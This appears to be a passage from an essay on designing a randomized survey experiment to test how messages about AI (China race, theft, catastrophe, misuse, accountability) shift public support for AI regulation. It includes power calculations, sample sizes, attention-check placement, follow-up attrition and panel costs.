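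A message about AI can reasonably be expected to shift support for a rule by 2 to 5 points, and a 10-point shift would be remarkable. The 14-point move towards faster development in the 2024 poll is well above that range, and the race argument's lasting effect in a contested debate is probably much smaller. Any one-sided test of a message in favour of rules probably overstates its lasting effect too.

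### The missing experiment

A test that could settle whether to use the China argument would randomly assign people to six groups. Five would each read a different message about AI, focused on race, theft, catastrophe, misuse or accountability. The sixth would read a text of the same length on another subject, so that all the groups are about equally tired or bored. Each message should have about three versions, assigned at random, so that one badly worded sentence doesn't decide the result for a whole theme.

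Half of each group would then read a reply. For the theft, catastrophe, misuse and accountability messages, the reply could be the usual argument that rules cost companies money, slow development and give officials too much power. Using the same reply for all four would keep the comparison fair. The race message needs a reply in favor of rules, such as Sheehan's point about China's own rules. In the group with no message, half would read only the argument against rules, which would show how much opponents gain when nobody answers them.

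Everyone would then answer three questions with the order of the answers rotated:

- Should the government set standards for how AI companies protect their models and systems, or should each company decide for itself?
- Should there be more regulation of AI than now, less, or about the same?
- Should AI development in the United States speed up, slow down, or continue at its present pace?

None of these questions mentions China or theft, so a difference between the groups can only come from the message. The questions need to be separate because a theft message could raise support for both security rules and faster AI development, and an advocate who measured only support for security rules would count that as a success. A fourth question, asking people to name the issues that matter most to them, would show whether any message makes AI matter more to them.

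Attention checks have to come before the message. If a message bores or angers some readers and they then fail a check, removing them leaves the group that saw the message with a different mix of people from the other groups, which defeats the purpose of random assignment.

About four weeks later, the researchers would ask the same questions again without repeating any message. They should publish their plan in advance and name the comparisons that matter most, such as the effect of the theft message on support for security rules and the effect of the race message on support for general regulation. Five messages and three outcomes make 15 comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent significance level would be about 54 percent.

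### How many people it would take

Suppose 60 percent of the control group support security standards and the theft message raises that to 65 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive. Each group then needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,470 people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance, and the second bracket reflects how much answers vary within the two groups. A test with six groups needs about 8,800 people. The 2018 experiment had about 500 in each group.

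Halving the effect a test must detect quadruples the sample it needs. A rise from 60 to 62 percent, which is plausible for a single short message, would take about 9,300 people per group and 56,000 in all to detect. Careless respondents also increase the sample needed. If 18 percent of the sample never read the message, a true effect of 5 points shows up as about 4, and each group needs roughly 2,200 people instead of 1,470. In data on 152,967 respondents, *A Note on Increases in Inattentive Online Survey-Takers Since 2020* (2022) found that inattention had increased on the marketplace Pew later tested and warned that it may dilute measured effects.

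To detect the same 5-point effect among Republicans alone, the experiment needs 1,470 Republicans in each group. Republicans make up about a third of likely voters, so a general sample would need about 26,000 people. Recruiting 8,800 Republicans directly would be far cheaper, and a campaign mainly worried about Republican votes should do that. The random-sample surveys on AI by Pew and by the Associated Press and NORC had between 2,100 and 3,500 respondents, so an experiment of this size would almost certainly have to use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Using volunteers is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll, because an experiment compares volunteers with other volunteers, but they may still respond to messages differently from everyone else.

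Adding the reply doubles the number of groups to twelve and the sample to about 17,600. An estimate among Republicans from a general sample would need about 52,000 people. The extra cost may be modest. A sales representative for one panel told Langer that the panel recommends paying people at least $8 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute survey costs about $1.33 a person, and the 8,800 extra people would add about $12,000 in pay, before the panel's fees.

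Samples of that size would show whether a message still works after a reply, but measuring how much the reply weakens it takes more people. If the reply cuts a 5-point effect to 2.5 points, the test has to detect a 2.5-point difference, which requires about 5,900 people in each group, or about 71,000 across all twelve.

The follow-up also requires a larger starting sample, because some people will not come back. If 70 percent do, each group has to start with 2,100 people to end with 1,470, which raises the total for the twelve-group version to about 25,200. Researchers would also have to check that people dropped out at similar rates in every group.

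Making the control group larger than the others would save money, because every message is compared with it. With about 2,400 people in the control group and 1,060 in each message group, the six-group version needs 7,700 people instead of 8,800 for the same precision. Researchers could also save money by asking the outcome questions both before and after the message. Asking twice made the 2024 poll hard to interpret, but here the control group would also answer twice, so any shift caused by repetition would cancel out. If first and second answers correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. However, people might stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* examines how the gap between the two questions changes results, and describes good practice as still underdeveloped.

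A campaign that can afford to survey only 8,800 people should drop the catastrophe, misuse and accountability messages rather than the other side's reply. It would then have six groups of about 1,470 people, who would see no message, the race argument or the theft argument, each with or without the reply. This smaller test could not show whether messages about China work better than messages on other subjects. It would show whether the theft argument raises support for security rules, whether it also makes people want faster development, and whether either effect remains after people see the reply.
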